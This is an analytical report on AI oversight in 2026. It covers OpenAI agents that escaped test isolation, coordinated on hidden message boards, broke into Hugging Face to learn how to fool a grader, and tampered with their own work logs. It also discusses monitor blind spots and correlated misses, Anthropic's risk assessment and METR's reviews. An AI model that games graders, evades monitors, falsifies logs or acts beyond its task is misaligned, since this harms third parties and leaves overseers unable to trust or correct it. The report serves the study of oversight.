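OpenAI did not realise for more than a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a specified flaw to break into software. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies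 of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The technical report by OpenAI gives the following sequence:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left each other notes on an internal service that supplied them with software, and some used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity around May 26 |
| June 26–27 | Agents took administrator control of the service | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the notes, and advised that the test did not have to stop |
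| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents made the service fail | Responders found the break-in, took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew about |
| July 7–10 | After the tests resumed, agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed | No alert that OpenAI has reported |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories | No alert that OpenAI has reported |
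| July 19–20 | Agents gained wide access to OpenAI's own research systems | A new alert led staff to evidence that linked the agents to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face cut off the attackers on July 13 and announced the break-in three days later. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. It published its account of the long-running model the same day.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

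The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as correct answers. But they believed that a grader would read the records of their work and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a general method of fooling the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grading worked. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

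The investigators found no sign of a plan to gain lasting power. The agents' reasoning about deception concerned the automated grader, and they rarely hid that reasoning. But they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and more than 90% of those already active on the board joined it anyway. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. The attack supports Carlsmith's point that power is useful for almost any aim, since agents trying to get a test score collected passwords, administrator rights and access to other people's servers.

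OpenAI had warnings well before the attack, so better recording alone would not have prevented it. Its staff saw unauthorised communication in May, traced it to the test in June and dealt with a serious break-in at the start of July. Each time, the work continued or soon resumed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

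At least 20% of the agents that METR examined showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and agents had produced false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones METR received. Settling this is important because logs are poor evidence about an agent if the agent can alter them.

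The investigation was limited. The team spent six days at OpenAI and had to answer seven agreed questions about a fixed period. It could not run the research model that did most of the damage. Its scope excluded whether the safeguards were adequate, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The team had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of words long, so it had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors and describing other agents' behaviour too charitably.

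METR's findings on the scale and apparent motive of the attack are still the best available, and OpenAI deserves credit for providing more data when asked. But the limited scope mattered. In September, six research groups said that the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

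OpenAI argues that the protections it gives its customers would have caught the attack. In preliminary experiments, an automatic reviewer from its products flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions it checked. Models were also more than a hundred times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in production. These results are good evidence that existing safeguards could have helped, although OpenAI chose and tested them on this case after learning what had happened. In this test, the company had weaker safeguards around an unreleased and highly persistent model than around the models it sold. WPS News' *AI Catastrophe Watch* (2026) reports that outside researchers have since found exploitable weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents.

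After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and tightened the controls on its research systems. In August it also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Incidents at other organisations

Companies other than OpenAI have also seen unauthorised behaviour of this kind. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

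Even an organisation that specialises in testing dangerous models can lose track of what they are doing. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work around the end of September, including tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of tests.

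These incidents can't be turned into a rate because nobody has published the number of sessions in which similar behaviour was possible, and a company that looks harder will find more incidents. A developer that reports many minor incidents may therefore be safer than one that reports none.

### Catching one attempt out of several

A developer could argue that its monitoring need not be perfect, because a model that kept misbehaving would sooner or later give itself away. Suppose that monitors cover 80% of a model's activity and recognise 80% of the bad acts in that part. The chance of catching any single bad act is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the chance of missing it is 36%. If the model makes five attempts and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of catching at least one is:

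$$1 - 0.36^5 \approx 99.4\%$$

The calculation is correct, and the argument works well against a model that misbehaves at random times and in varied ways. But the misses are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the unmonitored 20% is all one kind of work, such as a certain type of test, and a model misbehaves in only one kind of work. Its five attempts are then either all monitored or all unmonitored, and the chance of catching at least one falls to about 80%. If the monitor also misses a fifth of the types of bad act, and the model keeps repeating the same type, the chance is 64%, even if the model makes a thousand attempts.

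The Hugging Face attack shows how strong this correlation can be. If each of the 700 agents had given OpenAI an independent 1% chance of noticing the attack, OpenAI would have had less than a 0.1% chance of missing it. But OpenAI did miss it while it was happening. The agents were mostly copies of one model doing one kind of task in one environment, so the same gap in monitoring hid hundreds of them.

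Even when misses are independent, catching one attempt out of five may not be enough. On the original figures, there is an 89% chance that at least one of five attempts goes unnoticed (1 − 0.64^5). A developer can reduce this risk by stopping the model the first time it is caught, but the developer still has a 36% chance of missing the first attempt. That may be tolerable if a single bad act does little damage, but not if the first act could plant a hidden flaw in the next model.

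The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on what the monitor finds. If staff respond properly to only half of the alerts, the chance of stopping the model on any one attempt is 32%, and the chance of stopping it at least once in five attempts falls from 99.4% to about 85%. This worry seems realistic, because in June OpenAI's staff found the message board and let the test continue.

### What a clean log supports

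Before a release, a developer may point out that its employees have used the model for months and that the logs contain nothing serious. As with a passed test, this evidence is only as good as the chance of catching a model that misbehaves. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% suspicion that its model has made five serious attempts to act against it, and that monitors never raise false alarms. If the log is clean, its suspicion should change as follows:

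| Monitoring | Chance of catching at least one of five attempts | Suspicion after a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 99.4% | 0.07% |
| One kind of work is unmonitored | 80% | 2.2% |
| One kind of work is unmonitored, and the monitor is blind to some types of act | 64% | 3.8% |
| The model acts only when it will escape notice | 0% | 10% |

With good monitoring, a clean log is strong evidence that the model has behaved acceptably so far, with the access it has had. The model could still behave differently after release, when it may run as more copies, with different tools and with users who encourage it to misbehave. Even so, months of real work with opportunities to do harm are better evidence of a model's aims than a few hours of artificial tests.

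A developer that monitors its employees' coding sessions but not its training runs can say only that the model behaved well in those sessions. To claim more, it would need a reason to think the model behaves the same way elsewhere. The Hugging Face attack is a reason not to assume this, because the agents behaved far worse in an unusual test than OpenAI would have expected from its experience with its products.

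If a model can choose when to misbehave, a log with no incidents provides almost no evidence about its aims, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same log. The log would still show that the model had not caused serious visible damage, but a developer would know that anyway.

No developer can be sure which of these situations it is in, but it can investigate. It can ask people to act as a misbehaving model, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, and measure how often the monitors catch them. This gives a detection rate only for the kinds of misbehaviour that the testers think of, so the true rate is probably lower. The developer can also measure how well a model can act covertly. In early 2026, agents were weak at stealth, and in July they wrote openly about what they were doing, so the models of that period were unlikely to be patiently hiding their aims from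 competent monitors. Companies could therefore place some trust in those models' logs wherever they were actually looking, but they would need new evidence before trusting the logs of a more capable model.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Much of this reassurance depends on being able to read a model's reasoning. METR judged in the spring that monitoring was likely to work because the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025), written by a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and AISI, described such monitoring as a valuable opportunity for safety but warned that it is imperfect and lets some misbehaviour pass unnoticed.

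In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, an assessment by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how oversight was likely to change. *Loss of Oversight* draws partly on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. It covers audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident, and describes how the foundations of all three are likely to erode unless someone intervenes.

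In each of its pre-release tests of new frontier models, AISI then tracked the properties that make a model easy to monitor. On December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. GPT-6 Astra may be an example. When OpenAI released it in September, Axios reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that it outperformed earlier models but was also better at avoiding monitoring.

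The AISI finding is about how easily monitors could catch a model that misbehaved. It does not show that any model has used the decline in detectability to hide a plan, and developers may be able to reverse some of that decline through training. But it affects how much a developer can infer from its own logs. Suppose monitors had a 95% chance of catching serious misbehaviour by one model and have only a 60% chance with its successor. If the developer initially saw a 10% chance that each model was seriously misbehaving, a clean log would reduce that to about 0.6% for the first model but only to about 4.3% for the second. A developer that relies on clean logs to support a release therefore has to measure its monitors' detection rate again for each new model.

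## Developers' written risk assessments and outside reviews

Deciding whether a model is safe enough to use takes an argument as well as test results and monitoring logs. If the developer publishes that argument, other people can look for its weak steps. A safety case is the most demanding form of such an argument.

### What a safety case has to contain

A safety case begins with a claim specific enough that evidence could disprove it. For example, a developer might claim that its employees can use a model for coding, under certain controls, with almost no chance that the model sabotages its successors. The developer then divides this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence is enough. It also has to state its assumptions, answer the best objections it can find, and specify what new observation would invalidate the case.

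Test results don't show that a model is safe unless the developer also explains how they bear on the risk. Suppose a developer reports only that its model failed nine out of ten stealth tasks. Readers can't tell whether hiding sabotage in real work is harder than those tasks, or whether the model was trying to succeed. Nor can they tell whether one success in ten is acceptable, since that depends on how many attempts the model gets and how much damage a single attempt could do.

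Barrett and colleagues found Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro weak at this step from test results to real use. Outside reviewers may find such weaknesses more easily, because a developer's own staff usually want to use the model and so have less reason to look for flaws in the argument.

### Anthropic's formula

Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 assesses the company's models as of July 15 and has much of the structure of a safety case. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), Anthropic rates the risk as "low" for all four thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is less confident than before about automated research and substantially uncertain about new biological and chemical weapons.

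The argument about misalignment is the most formal and mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Model 2 appears to be more powerful, and Anthropic does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic considers eight pathways to a catastrophe. A model might do poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It might plant backdoors in code or poison training data to help a later model. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. It might also undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

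Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind that it has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect so many situations that training or testing should normally reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow circumstances, which tests could miss. For each kind *k*, Anthropic multiplies the probability *P* that it occurs, the expected harm *H* if it does, and the share *U* of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent:

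$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{k} P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

The ratings are in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low | Low |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure its terms. But the formula does show where the reassurance comes from. Anthropic's models sometimes break rules to finish difficult tasks, so the company cannot claim that known misalignment is improbable and has to argue that it does little harm. For pervasive misalignment, nearly all the reassurance comes from its low probability.

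### Eight claims that depend on the first

Anthropic supports the ratings with eight claims. The first concerns covert capabilities, meaning a model's ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose.

| Claim | Main support | If models did have strong covert capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Models did poorly on tests of hidden reasoning and disguised action | – |
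| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour seen so far was mostly an attempt to finish the task | Anthropic may have seen only what the models did not hide |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments and alignment tests revealed none | Clean records and clean tests would mean little |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, which Anthropic trusts less here | The rare cases would be even harder to find |
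| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would need several attempts, and monitors would catch one | Monitors might miss every attempt |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it from pervasive misalignment | Monitoring and other controls | Anthropic might not know there was anything to prevent |
| 7. The eight pathways are a sufficient list | Staff tried to think of others | The list could still be complete, but the argument that each pathway is safe would be weaker |
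| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A saboteur would struggle to hide it and has little motive | A sabotaged model could help to hide it |

An invented example shows how much the first claim matters. Suppose that, if models lack covert capabilities, there is a 0.1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, and safeguards fail to prevent 30% of its harm. The product is 0.03%. If models do have such capabilities, Anthropic's clean records are much weaker evidence, so suppose that the chance is 5% and that safeguards fail to prevent 90% of the harm. The product is then 4.5%, or 150 times as much. Someone who is 95% sure of the first claim should use the weighted average:

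$$0.95 \times 0.03\% + 0.05 \times 4.5\% \approx 0.25\%$$

Almost 90% of that figure comes from the 5% chance that the first claim is wrong, so better evidence about covert capability would help much more than further evidence for the other claims. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would also fail if the first did.

### The evidence about covert capability

The first claim was probably true of the models of July 2026. In spring 2026, METR found that agents were weak at stealth, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing. Anthropic's own tests also support the claim, but a model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately fail them.

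The Risk Report describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for reward. On a set of impossible coding tasks, the model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the desired behaviour was not to cheat. In other cases, when told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. The experiment shows that training can produce a model that behaves better because it is being tested, but not that ordinary models do the same, since Anthropic produced this behaviour on purpose.

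Another problem is that Anthropic's monitors mainly read a model's chain of thought, and errors in several training runs let this private reasoning affect the model's reward. A model trained this way can learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates that the errors affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. It had believed that it had removed almost all such errors, and then found more.

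### Would monitors catch one attempt?

For most harm from internal use, the fifth claim depends on four assumptions: a misaligned model would probably need several attempts, many of those attempts would be monitored, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the catastrophe. If each assumption has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 41% (0.8⁴). To raise that to 80%, each assumption would need about a 95% chance of holding.

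The second step looks weakest. One monitor reads the models' extended reasoning and covers all of it for the most common agent software. A stronger monitor, which also reads the instructions a model receives, covers 25% of the potentially consequential actions in common coding tools but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If that 0.2% sample were the only check on some kind of work, a model could misbehave about 350 times before the chance of sampling one bad act reached 50%. People review about 50 sessions a week.

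ai.rud.is also describes a group of agents that ran unmonitored on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed them only because one deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitors still do not cover every employee or all the work on such clusters.

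### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic first tried this kind of assessment in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. For each pathway to such a catastrophe, they judged how much reassurance came from the models' limited abilities, their apparent aims, the company's ability to detect bad behaviour, and factors specific to that pathway.

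In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance about plans that would require a model to work reliably and escape notice for a long time, but less about harm from a single action. The August 2026 argument has the same gap, because monitoring that catches a later attempt doesn't help if the first one does the damage.

In February 2026, Anthropic still rated the misalignment risk as very low. Its report argued first from what Anthropic expected given its experience with earlier models and its training methods, and then from its alignment tests. By August, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low", and its argument began with the claim that the models had limited covert capability. Anthropic repeated the new rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, including one in which AISI found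 that Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations.

Anthropic also thinks its formal arguments probably still support a rating of "very low". Raising the rating anyway was sensible, because the incidents were a reason to trust those arguments less. But this means the published argument did not determine the rating, so a reader who checked every step would still not know how Anthropic reached it. Mowshowitz adds that "very low" would contradict the report's eighth claim, because if the risk from engineered misalignment alone is low, the total risk cannot be lower.

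The rating for known biological and chemical weapons changed for a different reason. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology requests were off for contractors who rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges without the filters. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no sign of worrying misuse, but it retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". When it wrote the February report, it wrongly believed that the filters were on for these users, and more careful reasoning in the report would not have revealed the mistake.

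### How likely is "low"?

Mowshowitz says that Anthropic does not strictly define "very low" or "low". He would be inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium", but without numbers it's hard to know how much his estimate differs from Anthropic's.

In the report, Anthropic calls the risk from new biological weapons low, though the top of its estimated range is 400 times the bottom. Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that each capable group tries to create something much worse than COVID-19, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then releases the weapon, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk per decade of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the risk would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the range that Mowshowitz quotes from the report.

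Mowshowitz thinks several of these inputs are too low, and he can say so because Anthropic gave numbers. Anthropic described the misalignment risk only as "low", so a critic can only say that the rating seems wrong.

### A danger missing from the list

Anthropic's seventh claim is that its list of pathways is good enough. Mowshowitz replies that the company chose the eight pathways and then designed its defences and arguments around them, so doing well on those eight is weak evidence that the defences would work against a danger nobody listed. A fairer test would use dangers that the people designing the defences had not seen.

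The events of July 2026 came close to such a test. Anthropic's argument covers harm that a model causes on purpose and excludes sloppy work and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz points out that much of the damage at OpenAI was incidental. Agents trying to pass a test interfered with OpenAI's training and research systems, with no apparent plan to weaken later models. Offensive hacking isn't one of Anthropic's four threat models either, although ai.rud.is judges that it led to more of the changes in the report than anything else.

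Mowshowitz also objects to treating context-dependent misalignment as the milder kind. A model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has enough power to gain a lot by doing so. Such misalignment would be rare in tests and appear when it was most dangerous.

Anthropic lists four limitations in its own risk assessment: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes; their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger; they may recognise tests more often than it thinks; and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. All four are more serious for a stronger model.

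The report covers only models that existed on July 15, so it does not assess later ones. Before employees start using a new model, Anthropic does a much shorter review, which is mostly discussion among a few key people. Most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, saved during training. Anthropic at first limited the use of Model 2 to places with better controls. A new model may already have been in use inside Anthropic for some time before the long assessment is done.

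### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these documents, with different amounts of access:

| Date | Subject | What METR had | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The pilot report | The unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | Non-public material from Anthropic | Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating |
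| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Only the internal version of the report | Agreed that the risk was probably low, but found the argument inadequate |
| November 5, 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that models had crossed the early-warning threshold |

METR's May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, shows that METR was willing to reject Anthropic's reasoning. METR then prepared an updated version to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

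Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

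This agreement is much weaker evidence for the next model's safety than it may sound. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that reassurance shrinks as Anthropic makes its models more capable. To rely on the same "low" rating for a stronger model, a company would need the evidence about safeguards and aims that METR found lacking.

The October review also shows how withholding details gave readers too favourable a picture of Anthropic's monitoring. The company omitted some weaknesses from the public report, including simple ways to disable the monitoring, to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. That is a good reason, but the withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

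Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Reviewers may still soften their wording to avoid a veto, although the phrase "far from adequate" shows little sign of that.

### Had AI research doubled in speed?

The November review concerned Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which includes a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. It most fears a much faster process in which automated research multiplies effective scale by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

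The public version of the August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic hedged more in the private version. It gave a central estimate just under two, which it suspected was too high, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

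The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. If the central estimate is 1.95 and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is about a 43% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would lower this chance somewhat, but "not yet" was still a misleading way to report a nearly even chance.

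METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic about the level of catastrophic risk from the July models but disagrees about the warning. These views are compatible because research can speed up a great deal before any model can cause a catastrophe. Other evidence in the August report suggests that the models were some way from replacing researchers. On a test of diagnosing real problems from Anthropic's past work, Model 2 solved 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

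On the same day, METR published a wider study of the company's research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

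Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, and faster research across the industry is part of the danger. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts who had seen the evidence might disagree.

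### How independent is METR?

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

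METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR might have to withdraw if it followed similar rules.

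METR's published conclusions are some evidence against the charge. In May and again in October, METR said publicly that Anthropic's arguments were inadequate, which an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. Friendship could still influence METR in subtler ways, such as by affecting which possibilities it takes seriously. METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in three of the four reviews, but an independent reviewer would be expected to agree if the risk really was low, so this is little evidence about METR's independence.

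The objection about authority is stronger, because a bank supervisor has legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic at the company's invitation. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

Anthropic announced the new arrangement on October 15. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the terms. Six people from METR received company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, although it had one over the October review. However, the November redactions show that it can still withhold the evidence behind a conclusion.

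Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). These rules do not address the social ties that Gyges describes. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. With a wider group of evaluators, it would matter less if any one of them had friends at the company.

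Greater access improves a review. When METR tested Mythos 5 before its release in June, it could do little more than send the model tasks. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but needed more time, tests and information to be confident.

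An evaluator can also be useful without authority, because the company has to prepare for its questions. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models broke into real systems. While collecting records for METR in August, staff noticed a set the search had missed, and it contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

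Even with better access, evaluators have no agreed standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to check it, but companies rarely make precise claims about losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to take control. Anthropic's August report partly meets the first need, because critics can challenge each of its eight claims separately. But if a developer calls a risk "low" without defining the term, even an evaluator with perfect access couldn't show that the claim was false.

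### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

The other two companies publish a different mix of documents:

| Company | Main published assessment | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Periodic reports on all its relevant models, including some it has not released | METR's published reviews of the arguments, and embedded evaluators since October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Assessments of particular models against its High and Critical thresholds, and accounts of major incidents | Tests by METR, AISI and Irregular, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
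| Google DeepMind | Capability levels in its framework, and a 2025 safety case for internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro | A detailed review by Barrett and colleagues, who had limited contact with the company |

OpenAI's approach is clearer about capability. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, outsiders could look up the definition of that level and compare it with AISI's later results. The approach is less helpful for assessing the risk from misalignment, which depends on how a model's aims, its abilities and the company's controls combine.

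Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was narrower than Anthropic's report and easier to test, because it relied on the claim that the model lacked particular abilities. Like Anthropic's first claim, that argument no longer holds once a model becomes good at acting covertly. Anthropic's report also makes arguments about aims and safeguards, but most of them depend on the company noticing if something were wrong.

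## Release decisions from 2019 to 2026

A developer's risk assessment matters to the public mainly if it changes what the developer does with a model. Since 2019, developers have delayed, restricted or cancelled several releases because of what a model might do or help people do. The early fears were mostly about misuse, but by September 2026 OpenAI was cancelling a model because of how the model itself behaved.

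### GPT-2: a release in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk. The evidence for this was thin, because OpenAI could show that the text was often convincing but had no example of anyone misusing the model.

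In 2019 OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth of the full size, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Outside researchers studied the smaller versions in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the full model added little to the risk that people would believe generated text.

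By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two other researchers had already published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so a longer delay would have protected very little. People later used stronger models to write spam in bulk, which was the kind of misuse OpenAI had feared from this earlier one.

### GPT-4: seven months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company was worried that the model might give dangerous advice on chemistry and hacking, produce false information, or be able to act on its own. More than fifty outside specialists looked for harmful behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, examined whether early versions could copy themselves and gather money and computing power. The early versions could not do this effectively, although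 in one exercise the model falsely told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight and got the worker to solve a puzzle meant to block automated programs.

OpenAI also asked forecasters how the release would affect competition between AI companies. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI released the model without this delay, after training it to refuse many more harmful requests.

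The testing schedule did not cover every version of GPT-4. Microsoft had put one into its Bing search engine in February 2023, five weeks before the official release, and the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. Neither launch led to a catastrophe, which is consistent with the finding that GPT-4 was not capable enough to keep itself running without human help.

### Claude Opus 4: release with extra safeguards

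In May 2025 Anthropic feared that Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. In Anthropic's planning trial, people who used the model scored far higher than people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for this risk, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

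Anthropic released the model to the public despite its doubt about the threshold, and switched on stricter protections the same day. These included filters for a narrow range of dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had prepared the protections in advance, so its doubt caused little delay.

This case is harder to judge because the filters were later found to have been off for some contractors for almost a year. Anthropic found no worrying misuse in the saved conversations. That is mildly reassuring about the model, but these contractors were doing paid rating work, so probably few of them wanted a weapon.

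### OpenAI's open-weight model: a delay before an irreversible step

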